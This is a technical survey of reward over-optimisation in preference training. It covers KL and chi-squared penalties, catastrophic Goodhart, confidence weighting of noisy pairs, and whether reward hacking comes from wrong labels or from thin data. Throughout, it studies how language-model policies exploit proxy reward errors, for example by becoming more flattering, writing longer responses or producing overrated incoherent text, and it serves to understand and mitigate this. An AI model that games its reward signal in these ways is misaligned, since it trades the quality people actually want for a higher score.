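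These percentages are the same whether the 3-point lead rests on hundreds of consistent comparisons or on an accident of training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, in which the reward arrives at the end of the response and the penalty is spread over its tokens. The penalty on each token is approximately $\beta$ times the policy's gain in log-probability over the reference model. Because this penalty does not depend on how reliable the reward is, an unreliable reward moves the policy as far as a reliable one of the same size.

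In DPO, $\beta$ only scales the margin between the two responses in a pair, so with a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift in their log-probability ratio is enough to reach the same margin. It does not control how far the policy diverges overall from the reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) gives an example with three possible responses and two contradictory pairs, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, any policy that also does so minimises the loss. One such policy produces A and B half the time each. Another almost always produces C, which appears in neither pair, and it minimises the loss at every value of $\beta$.

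### Gold reward and distance

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation against distance in 2022. They wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Under the first formula, the gold reward initially rises in proportion to $d$, peaks at $d = a/2b$, and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Under the second, it returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then found that it held up to $n = 60{,}000$,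 which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data.

One result particularly supports the distance view. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimised against the same proxy, reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but it did not over-optimise sooner.

Gao and colleagues got less encouraging results when they varied the strength of the KL penalty itself. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. At a given divergence, a penalised policy had a higher proxy reward than an unpenalised one but no measurably higher gold reward. The penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, much as stopping early would have. The researchers warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings, and they set the penalty to zero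 in all their other reinforcement learning runs.

This finding supports the claim that distance matters, but it weakens the case for using the penalty to control it. A developer who could measure the gold reward would do as well by stopping training when it peaks. Without a gold reward, the penalty is still useful because the policy settles at some distance from its starting point instead of continuing to move away.

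Gao and colleagues also found that KL divergence is a poor basis for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-$n$ selection, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. A limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too loose or too strict for another.

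More recent experiments showed a clearer benefit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares several restraints, tuning each one separately for every model size. Training with a KL penalty raised the win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 20.6% to 27.6% at 1.5 billion, and from 26.3% to 52.8% at 3 billion. Training without any restraint usually improved results only modestly. This is consistent with the 2022 result, because an unrestrained run can continue past its peak, and stopping it early might have helped as much as the penalty did.

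Two alternatives in the same experiments complicate the case for limiting how far the policy moves. One used a KL penalty but replaced the reference model from time to time with a more recent policy, which lets the policy move further in total. It reached 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2%, close to the results with a fixed reference. The other, gradient regularisation, penalises the size of the gradient and had no KL term. It consistently did best in this comparison, so staying close to the original reference model is not the only useful constraint.

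### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that the same pattern would appear. Rafailov and colleagues looked for it in 2024 with the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. SLiC stops training on a pair once its margin reaches 1. They trained open language models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. For each loss and size, they tried seven values of $\beta$, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

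All three losses led to over-optimisation. As $\beta$ fell and the policies moved further from the reference model, the win rate rose and then declined. At the lowest values of $\beta$, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as their divergence kept growing. The smallest model moved furthest and over-optimised almost immediately. IPO kept policies closer to the reference model at the same $\beta$, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation. This fits IPO's finite target for the margin.

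Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fit these win rates well. Its typical error was half that of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence, but a curve quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula. The exact shape is therefore uncertain, especially since each win rate came from 256 prompts and has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points. The rise and fall in win rates is better supported, because it recurred across losses and model sizes, and in further tests with a Gemma model on the Anthropic conversations.

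The decline did not show up in ordinary training statistics. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit rewards at picking the preferred response was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who chose $\beta$ by these measures could easily pick an over-optimised model.

Rafailov and colleagues also found that response length explained more of the variation in implicit reward in weaker models and under smaller KL budgets. They suggest that a model that can move only a little relies on simple features. If so, a strict limit reduces the total movement, but a larger share of that movement goes into crude habits such as writing longer responses.

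### How the limit should grow with the data

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave a higher gold reward and less over-optimisation, but they found no neat formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If $K$ is the KL budget, the largest divergence the policy may reach, and $M$ is the number of comparisons, the attainable gain grows roughly as

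$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log M\}}$$

They derive this from a simplified model in which each possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation $s$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. The gain, meaning the improvement in average reward over the starting policy, then has two upper bounds:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; s\sqrt{2K}, \qquad \text{gain} \;\le\; s\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$$

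The first bound comes from the limit on divergence. Raising the average of a Gaussian by $\delta$ standard deviations requires at least $\delta^2/2$ nats of divergence, so a limit of $K$ nats allows a rise of at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The second bound comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a new prompt, and they provide no information about the rest. Even if the comparisons determined the quality of the relevant responses exactly, the policy could do no better than choose the best one, and the best of $N$ Gaussian draws lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average.

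A larger budget therefore brings no further gain once $K$ exceeds about $\log(pM)$. With $p = 0.01$ and 100,000 comparisons, the second bound is 3.90 standard deviations, and a budget of 7.6 nats is enough to reach it. Doubling the data raises the useful budget by only 0.7 nats and the bound to 4.07. Noisy labels lower the gain that can be guaranteed with a given number of comparisons, but they do not change the form of the law.

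This derivation explains why a larger budget stops helping, but not why it lowers the gold reward. In the proof that the gain is attainable, the proxy reward for each response is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. This proxy is correct on average for whichever responses the policy produces, so optimising it harder never lowers the expected gold reward. The decline seen in experiments must come from proxies that are too high for some responses. An accurate enough estimate of the reward would make the KL limit unnecessary, which is also what the uncertainty penalties are meant to do.

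To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. This model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against each proxy on 128 new prompts, using two methods, and recorded the highest gold reward. The first method selected the response with the highest proxy reward from up to 8,192 responses. The second, tilting, reweighted the same responses by the exponential of their proxy reward, which approximates the exact KL-penalised solution.

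They then fitted four curves to the peak gains. The table shows how much of the variation each curve explained in some of the settings. In the noisy condition, the random labels differed from the clean ones in 33.6% of pairs.

| Proxy, labels and method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean, best-of-$n$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy, best-of-$n$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
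| 1.7 billion, noisy, best-of-$n$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, clean, tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiments clearly show that returns to more data diminish very quickly. The evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and slightly better with noisy labels. The two curves have nearly the same shape over this range of $M$. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with clean labels.

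The budget rule has less direct support, because the fits describe the height of the peak and not the divergence at which it occurs. Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy. Reinforcement learning uses much more divergence than best-of-$n$ selection for the same gain, so a budget in nats from these experiments does not apply directly to it. It is safer to draw a relative conclusion, that ten times as much data justifies only a slightly looser limit.

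### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL limit works well when extreme proxy rewards are very rare under the reference model, because making them common requires a large divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the limit can fail completely when such rewards are not rare enough. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

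Suppose the chance that a response's proxy reward exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$, and that the extreme values come from errors. Under the reference model, one response in a billion then scores above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, gains more than 10 points of average proxy reward. The divergence is only about 0.15 nats:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx 0.01 \times \log\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} - 0.01 \approx 0.15$$

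When the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy that gives responses scoring above a million one time in 100,000 can gain at least 10 in average proxy reward with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats from the reference model. With Gaussian rewards of standard deviation 1, a gain of 10 requires at least 50 nats. Heavy-tailed errors therefore allow the proxy reward to grow without limit while the divergence approaches zero and the true utility stays at the reference model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

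They also prove that if the error and the true utility are independent and both have light tails, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the true utility grow without limit. But independence is a demanding condition. For example, a reward model might be exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for middling ones. With suitable Gaussian distributions, the highest proxy rewards then belong almost entirely to middling responses with large positive errors, and selecting more strongly for high proxy reward brings the average true utility back to where it started.

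Existing reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly bell-shaped scores, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. The best example was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They did not search exhaustively, and they measured the tails of the reward, not of its error. On this evidence, heavy tails are a risk for future reward models but probably don't explain the hacking that others had already observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that in those cases the errors depended on the true utility.

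### A stronger penalty

The loophole exists because KL divergence charges for the logarithm of a probability ratio. Making a response a million times likelier costs only twice as much, per use, as making it a thousand times likelier. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose charging for the ratio itself. Apart from a constant factor and shift, this is the chi-squared divergence:

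$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - 1\right)$$

In the example above, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 50,000. No policy can raise its average proxy reward by more than the reward's standard deviation times $\sqrt{2D_{\chi^2}}$, so limiting the chi-squared divergence closes the loophole whenever that standard deviation is finite.

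Huang and colleagues give a different reason for the choice, based on coverage. If the preference data consist of responses from the reference model, they contain relatively few examples of a response that the policy writes 100 times as often as the reference model does. Huang and colleagues prove that the reward model's average error on the policy's responses is at most about $\sqrt{1 + D_{\chi^2}}$ times its typical error on the reference model's. The chi-squared penalty is therefore a form of pessimism that uses the policy's distance from the reference model as the measure of uncertainty.

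Their training method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO. If $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the probability ratios $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the chosen and rejected responses, the margin becomes

$$m_{\chi} = \beta\,(z_w + \log z_w) - \beta\,(z_l + \log z_l)$$

and the method cuts off extreme values. Without the terms $z_w$ and $z_l$, this would be DPO's margin. The logarithms remain because the derivation needs them, so χPO in fact applies both penalties. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the rejected response's probability stays fixed. To reach a margin of 2, DPO has to make the chosen response about 485 million times likelier, whereas χPO has to make it only about 18 times likelier. χPO restrains decreases much less, because $z_l$ can only fall to zero.

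Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses. Half the time, the reference model writes a decent response worth 0.5. It rarely writes the second, an excellent response worth 1, or the third, which is worth 0. The rest of the time it writes the fourth, also worth 0. If neither rare response appears in the data, the reward model may swap their scores, so that the worthless one gets a 1. When each rare response has a probability of 0.5% and $\beta$ is 0.1, the KL-penalised policy writes this overrated response 60% of the time, and its true average reward is 0.20, below the reference model's 0.26. With both penalties, the policy writes it 3% of the time, and its true average reward is 0.47.

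The KL penalty would work in this example with a better choice of $\beta$, since the average is 0.42 at $\beta = 0.2$. Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate problem in which no value of $\beta$ works for DPO. Their general guarantee is that χPO performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, whereas DPO's performance can depend on how well the data cover every policy it might choose. The guarantee assumes that implicit reward differences stay bounded even for responses that appear in no recorded pair, and the loss on recorded pairs cannot ensure this by itself. The best $\beta$ also depends on how well the data cover the unknown best policy, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to set it from the data.

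χPO was tested by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. Each figure below is the average of three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
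| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods tied at DPO's standard setting (first row). χPO did better when the penalty was too weak or training went on too long. The same $\beta$ limits the policy more strictly in χPO than in DPO, which explains part of this advantage. The experiment shows that χPO is much less sensitive to bad settings, but not that it produces a better model than well-tuned DPO. This still helps developers who have no gold reward to tune against.

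### Doing without confidence estimates

Defenders of distance limits can argue that, unlike weighting, a limit does not require anyone to know which examples are doubtful. Huang and colleagues consider estimating uncertainty efficiently perhaps the greatest barrier to pessimism in language models. The KL penalty and χPO require only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to a response.

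This reply has some merit because confidence estimates can be wrong. Five reward models agreed in overrating the incoherent list of cancer-curing herbs, but a distance limit would penalise it as long as the reference model rarely wrote anything like it.

But a distance limit also relies on an assumption, that the reward is reliable near the reference model. This is most plausible when the preference pairs come from the reference model, as Huang and colleagues assume. Many public datasets contain responses from other models, so a policy can stay close to its starting point while writing text that is rare in the reward model's training data. A distance limit also offers little protection against wrong labels on familiar text. If annotators consistently prefer flattering answers, and the reference model already writes them fairly often, the policy can become much more flattering with only a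 small increase in divergence. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also block correctly labelled improvements that need as much divergence. Developers can combine a moderate limit with weights or uncertainty penalties, but they then still need the confidence estimates.

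## Whether down-weighting changes the final model or only the speed of learning

Down-weighting uncertain examples might only delay reward hacking, even if uncertainty is measured perfectly. If training continues for long enough, many small gradient steps can produce the same policy as a few large ones. Whether this happens depends on where the weight enters the loss and on the training conditions.

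### One doubtful pair under five losses

If a pair's recorded label has a 70% chance of being right, then $q = 0.7$ and the confidence factor $2q-1$ is 0.4. For such a pair, the table compares plain DPO, DPO with its loss multiplied by 0.4, GDPO (which multiplies the margin by 0.4), conservative DPO (cDPO) with a softened label of 0.7, and an energy factor of 1.3 on both responses. The figures come from the loss formulas, not from any paper or experiment.

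In one case, the pair appears in the data once. In the other, it appears many times, with 70% of the labels favouring response A and 30% favouring response B, and every label has a stated confidence of 0.7. The margin $m$ is then A's lead over B.

| Loss | Pull of one label at $m=0$ | Margin where the pull stops, labelled once | Margin where it stops, labels split 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | never stops | 0.85 |
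| DPO, loss times 0.4 | 0.20 | never stops | 0.85 |
| GDPO, margin times 0.4 | 0.20 | never stops | 2.12 |
| cDPO, label 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Energy factor 1.3 | 0.65 | never stops | 0.65 |

Every pull except cDPO's has the form $wc\,\sigma(-cm)$, where $w$ multiplies the loss and $c$ multiplies the margin. At $m=0$ this equals $wc/2$, and it stays positive at every margin, so a pair labelled once never stops pulling. With split labels, 30% of them pull the other way, and the average is

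$$0.7\,wc\,\sigma(-cm) - 0.3\,wc\,\sigma(cm) = wc\,\big(0.7 - \sigma(cm)\big)$$

The average pull is zero when $cm = \log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, so the margin stops at $0.85/c$, whatever the value of $w$. Under cDPO, a single label pulls with strength $0.7 - \sigma(m)$, which is zero at $m = 0.85$. With split labels, the average pull is $0.58 - \sigma(m)$, because $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$, so the margin stops at $\log(0.58/0.42) = 0.32$.

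Loss weighting, GDPO and cDPO therefore start with the same gradient but end with different margins. In practice, a developer using GDPO or cDPO would probably merge the votes into one entry with a soft label of 0.7. GDPO would then raise the margin without limit, while cDPO would stop at 0.85, the margin that reproduces the 70% preference.

The energy factor of Houliston and colleagues enlarges the first update from a doubtful pair. The pull stays larger than DPO's until the margin reaches about 1.1, and is smaller after that.

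How much these differences matter depends on when training stops. Suppose that the pair is the only training example and that its gradient keeps the same size and direction. In suitable units of time, the margin then grows at a rate equal to the pull, and for a weighted DPO loss the solution is

$$m + e^m - 1 = w\,t$$

The weight appears only in the product $wt$, so a weight of 0.4 makes the pair take 2.5 times as long to reach any given margin and changes nothing else. The next table gives the pair's margin at three values of $t$ when the pair is labelled once.

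| Loss | $t = 0.2$ | $t = 8.4$ | $t = 152$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| DPO, loss times 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.16 | 4.06 |
| GDPO, margin times 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.43 | 7.75 |
| cDPO, label 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Energy factor 1.3 | 0.12 | 1.95 | 4.25 |

At the earliest time, loss weighting, GDPO and cDPO are almost indistinguishable, and each has moved the policy 60% less than DPO has. At the latest time, the pair's margin under loss weighting is four-fifths of its margin under DPO, while its margin under GDPO is larger than under DPO. GDPO overtakes DPO at a margin of about 3.

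### A separate beta for each pair

GDPO overtakes DPO because its factor has the same effect as a smaller $\beta$ for the doubtful pair. A smaller $\beta$ slows the first steps but also lets the model move further from the reference model.

At $\beta = 0.1$ and with split labels, DPO stops when the ratio of A's probability to B's is about 4,800 times what it was under the reference model. With the energy factor, training stops at about 680 times, and with GDPO at about 1.6 billion times. A developer who wants the policy to stay close to the reference model where the evidence is weak would therefore choose a factor above 1, as Houliston and colleagues did, and accept larger early updates.

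Tuning $\beta$ changes the absolute numbers but not this contrast. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses a larger $\beta$ of 0.3 for GDPO, and at that value GDPO still ties the doubtful pair to the reference model 2.5 times less tightly than a certain pair. The size of an update is proportional to $\beta$ times the pull, so GDPO's first update is 0.06 for the doubtful pair and 0.15 for a certain pair. The doubtful pair's update is therefore attenuated relative to the other pairs, but it is still slightly larger than DPO's 0.05.

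Some researchers vary $\beta$ deliberately. *β-DPO* (2024) adjusts $\beta$ according to the quality of the preference data. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that this method sets one value for each batch, and that the value depends strongly on how many examples the hardware processes at once. It instead sets $\beta$ for each pair by examining how the model's preference responds to small changes in $\beta$.

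### When the network fits all its training data

A real model learns from many pairs at once, and researchers have studied the effect of weights in that setting mainly in image classification. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs. They multiplied the loss for one class by a constant, using class weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). They counted how many test images each network classified as dogs.

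The weights had a large effect on that count early in training, but no clear relationship remained by the end. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, and networks with the same weights but different random starting points agreed on 78%. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine networks, which makes agreement more likely, but the weights evidently had little effect on the final predictions.

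Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further just by making its scores larger, so the loss has no minimum. As the scores grow, the loss on easy examples becomes negligible, and the examples nearest the boundary determine where the boundary goes. In a linear model, the boundary approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes, called the maximum-margin solution. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that weights cannot change this solution, because giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and duplicates do not alter the widest gap.

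Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out how much the weights affect the speed. For a linear model on separable data, they proved that after $t$ steps the distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\log n + D_{\text{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t}$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $w$ is the list of weights scaled to add up to 1, $M$ limits how extreme the weights can be, and $\gamma^*$ is the widest possible gap. $p^*$ lists how much each example contributes to the maximum-margin solution, and hard examples near the boundary contribute most. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how quickly the model approaches the solution but not the solution itself. Convergence is fastest when the weights favour hard examples. Methods that down-weight pairs with a low margin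 therefore delay fitting them, which is useful if those labels are wrong and training stops before the model fits them.

DPO has the same kind of loss, with a positive margin corresponding to a correct classification. A policy that can give every recorded pair a positive margin, including the mislabelled ones, should eventually fit them all, whatever positive weights they have. The evidence is less complete for neural networks than for linear models. Xu and colleagues proved only that the size of the gap does not depend on the weights when regularisation is very weak, and illustrated this using a network with five hidden units.

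Byrd and Lipton also flipped 5% of the labels in each class. The class weights still had little effect, because the network could fit the wrong labels too. Byrd and Lipton did not weight the flipped images less than the others, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about confidence weighting.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the example weights' effect by keeping the scores from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore it. Byrd and Lipton call the L2 remedy perplexing, because the example weights' effect then depends on the strength of an apparently unrelated penalty. Removing examples from one class changed the final predictions, and reweighting the loss did not reverse the change. Since removing an example is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, a zero weight has a lasting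 effect that a small positive weight may lack.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the logistic loss, which falls exponentially as the margin grows, so a constant weight soon matters less than a slight difference in margin. They replaced the exponential tail with one that falls as a power of the margin. For linear models, the final solution then depends on the weights, and examples with larger weights tend to get larger margins. In tests on shifted data, neural networks trained with their weighted loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with the weighted standard loss.

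They also note that adding a constant to a score has the same long-run effect as a weight, while multiplying the score changes the final solution. This distinction applies to the preference losses. When the margin $m$ is large, $-\log\sigma(m+\delta)$ is close to $e^{-\delta}e^{-m}$, so an uncertainty difference of $\delta = 1$ in the additive penalty of Houliston and colleagues eventually acts like a loss weight of 0.37. The penalty's effect should therefore also fade on separable data.

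A multiplier's effect lasts, but in very long training GDPO's would, surprisingly, require the largest margins for the pairs rated least certain. The maximum-margin solution requires every pair's multiplied margin to reach the same minimum. If that minimum is 1, a certain pair needs a margin of at least 1, and the doubtful pair, with its factor of 0.4, needs at least 2.5. With an energy factor of 1.3, the doubtful pair needs only 0.77. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes a related method for classifiers, importance tempering, which puts a temperature inside the formula that turns scores into probabilities and reportedly works for very large networks. In preference training, a designer would still have to decide whether doubt should raise or lower the multiplier.

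### Stopping early

Preference tuning rarely resembles training for 1,000 epochs on the same photographs. It often makes one pass through the data at a low learning rate, so defenders of down-weighting can argue that the limit of long training is irrelevant. The bound from Xu and colleagues supports this argument because it shrinks only as $1/\log t$. Halving its value at 1,000 steps would require training for a million steps.

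Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. The predictions of the models trained with the most extreme example weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, and at that point in the experiment the weights still affected the predictions.

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studies how weights affect that early period of training. A small network was trained on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common classes apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the rare classes apart only at step 183. With larger weights on the rare classes, it improved on all four classes together and had made balanced progress by step 70.

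They explain this order with a simplified model that has a squared loss and freely adjustable features. If $R$ is the ratio of common to rare examples, the delay between learning the first distinction and the last, as a multiple of the time taken to learn the first, is

$$\sqrt{R} - 1 \;\;\text{without weights}, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{2(R+1)}}{\sqrt{R}+1} - 1 \;\;\text{with weights}$$

For $R = 10$ these are 2.16 and 0.13. Both versions of the model end with the same scores, so the weights change only the order and timing of learning. In preference training, the corresponding aim would be to have the policy learn from reliable pairs first and to stop training before it has learned much from the others. This extrapolates from Zhao and Thrampoulidis, who studied rare classes with correct labels and whose theory covers only behaviour on the training data.

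The argument for weighting is simpler when training makes a single pass over the data. Each pair produces one update, a weight of 0.4 reduces that update by 60%, and training never returns to the pair to make up the difference. But many similar pairs can have the same effect as repeated passes. If thousands of labels reward flattery, a single epoch reinforces it thousands of times, and giving all those labels a weight of 0.4 may only increase the number the policy needs to learn flattery by a factor of 2.5.

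A short training run favours some weighting formulas over others. Houliston and colleagues trained for one epoch, at a learning rate reported as $10^{-7}$ in the main text and $10^{-6}$ in an appendix. Many margins probably stayed below 1.1, where applying an energy factor to both responses makes the update larger. If so, smaller updates from uncertain pairs cannot explain why this method scored higher than DPO.

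The GDPO paper includes a closer test of pure loss weighting. Its variant of IPO, GIPO, leaves the form of the target unchanged and multiplies the squared loss by $(2p-1)^2$, so a pair with $p = 0.7$ gets a weight of 0.16. On the Anthropic harmlessness prompts, the GIPO model's answers beat GPT-4's in 51.9% of comparisons, compared with 43.4% for IPO. The difference was negligible on helpfulness (21.9% and 21.7%) and on everyday planning (31.8% and 31.5%). The researchers also halved $\beta$ for GIPO, which moves the target further from the reference model, so even the gain on harmlessness may not come from the weights. Afzali and colleagues' comparison of weighting formulas, described earlier, is better evidence that weights matter in ordinary training runs, because it kept the annotator and the labels fixed.

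### Competition for shared parameters

Weights can also change the final model without early stopping if the policy cannot satisfy all the pairs at once. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyses DPO with unlimited data and labels drawn from the true preferences. The paper proves that DPO finds the implicit rewards closest to the true ones among those the policy can express, where closeness depends on the number of comparisons of each kind. These numbers affect the result when the policy cannot express the true rewards exactly, but not when it can. Loss weights act like changes in the numbers, so the same is true of them.

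Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each the same probability. The policy has one adjustable parameter, and any change that makes A more likely relative to C makes B less likely relative to C by the same factor. The implicit rewards are therefore $a$ for A, $-a$ for B and 0 for C. Comparisons between A and C raise $a$ because A is better than C, while the other comparisons lower it because B is the best of the three. If comparisons between A and C are common enough, DPO makes A the most likely response and B the least likely, and the average true reward falls below the reference model's.

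At the start of training, where $a = 0$, a comparison between A and C pulls $a$ up with strength $\sigma(1) - 0.5 = 0.23$. One between A and B pulls it down with strength 0.46, since $a$ counts twice in that margin, and one between B and C pulls it down with strength 0.38. The net pull is therefore upward if comparisons between A and C are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other kinds. If they are ten times as common, giving them a weight of 0.3 restores the right order.

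This example supports weighting in general more than confidence weighting in particular. The factor $2p-1$ is 0.46 for A against C, 0.46 for A against B and 0.76 for B against C. With these weights, the comparisons between A and C would still outweigh the others, and the policy would still prefer the wrong response. The error comes from an unbalanced dataset, which a measure of doubt about each label does not detect.

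Large language models have many parameters, and with repeated passes they may be able to fit every pair in a finite dataset. The analysis by Gopalan and colleagues assumes unlimited data, so there is no fixed set of pairs to memorise. A single pass through a large and varied dataset is closer to that assumption than the cat and dog experiment is. Training only small add-on weights, as in low-rank adaptation, further limits what the policy can fit. In these conditions, a mislabelled pair pulls the model away from what it learns from correctly labelled pairs with the same features, so lowering the mislabelled pair's weight helps the model learn the correct preference.

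Weights can change the final model only if they differ between the conflicting labels. Xu and colleagues show that weights determine the final solution where a linear model cannot separate the data. But a factor common to all the weights cancels, which is why DPO and the loss weighted by 0.4 both stopped at a margin of 0.85 in the first table. If the seven labels in ten that favour A kept a weight of 1 and the other three had a weight of 0.4, the margin would instead stop at $\log(0.7/0.12) = 1.76$. That is an improvement only if the three labels were mistakes. If they reflected real preferences, the weights would overstate the preference for A.

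Down-weighting is therefore most likely to improve the final model in a short run where reliable pairs with larger weights contradict the doubtful ones. If no reliable pair contradicts a wrong label, or if training makes many passes over the data, a small positive weight mostly delays learning the wrong label. A developer who needs a lasting effect can delete the doubtful pair, give it a finite target or regularise the policy more strongly.

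Slower learning can also make a weighted method look safer than it is. If a weighted run and an unweighted run stop after the same number of steps, the weighted policy has usually changed less, and it may score better only because the unweighted run has passed its peak. Comparing the two at several points in training, and at equal divergence from the reference model, would show whether weighting produces a better final model or only slows learning.

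## Whether reward hacking comes from wrong labels or from thin data

Down-weighting can only change the influence of pairs that are in the dataset, so how well it defends against reward hacking depends on where the misleading signal comes from. A developer can down-weight or correct wrong labels. But when the problem comes from responses that the data barely cover, the dataset may contain only one misleading pair, or no relevant pair at all.

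### How label noise and coverage interact

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that reward hacking comes from wrong labels. Reward models memorise noisy labels, it argues, and policy training then amplifies the errors. It estimates that the noise in public preference datasets ranges from minor discrepancies to nearly 50%. It also objects that most existing remedies assume uniform error rates, although annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), for example, proves that its noise-tolerant loss improves the policy, but only if the chance of a wrong label is the same for every example.

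Wrong labels cannot fully explain reward hacking, because Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation with labels that always agreed with the gold model. Random errors also tend to cancel as data accumulate. Aouad and colleagues found that their scaling trend persisted with noisy labels, and they suggest that noise only raises the number of comparisons needed for the errors to cancel.

When data are thin, ordinary disagreement among annotators can make the worse response look better. Suppose response A's reward is 1 higher than response C's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C still wins 27% of comparisons, without any annotator making a mistake. If the dataset compares the two responses 11 times, C wins the majority about 5% of the time. If it compares them only once, C wins 27% of the time, and there is no other label to outweigh the result. More comparisons do not help against a bias that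 annotators share, because the new labels will have the same bias.

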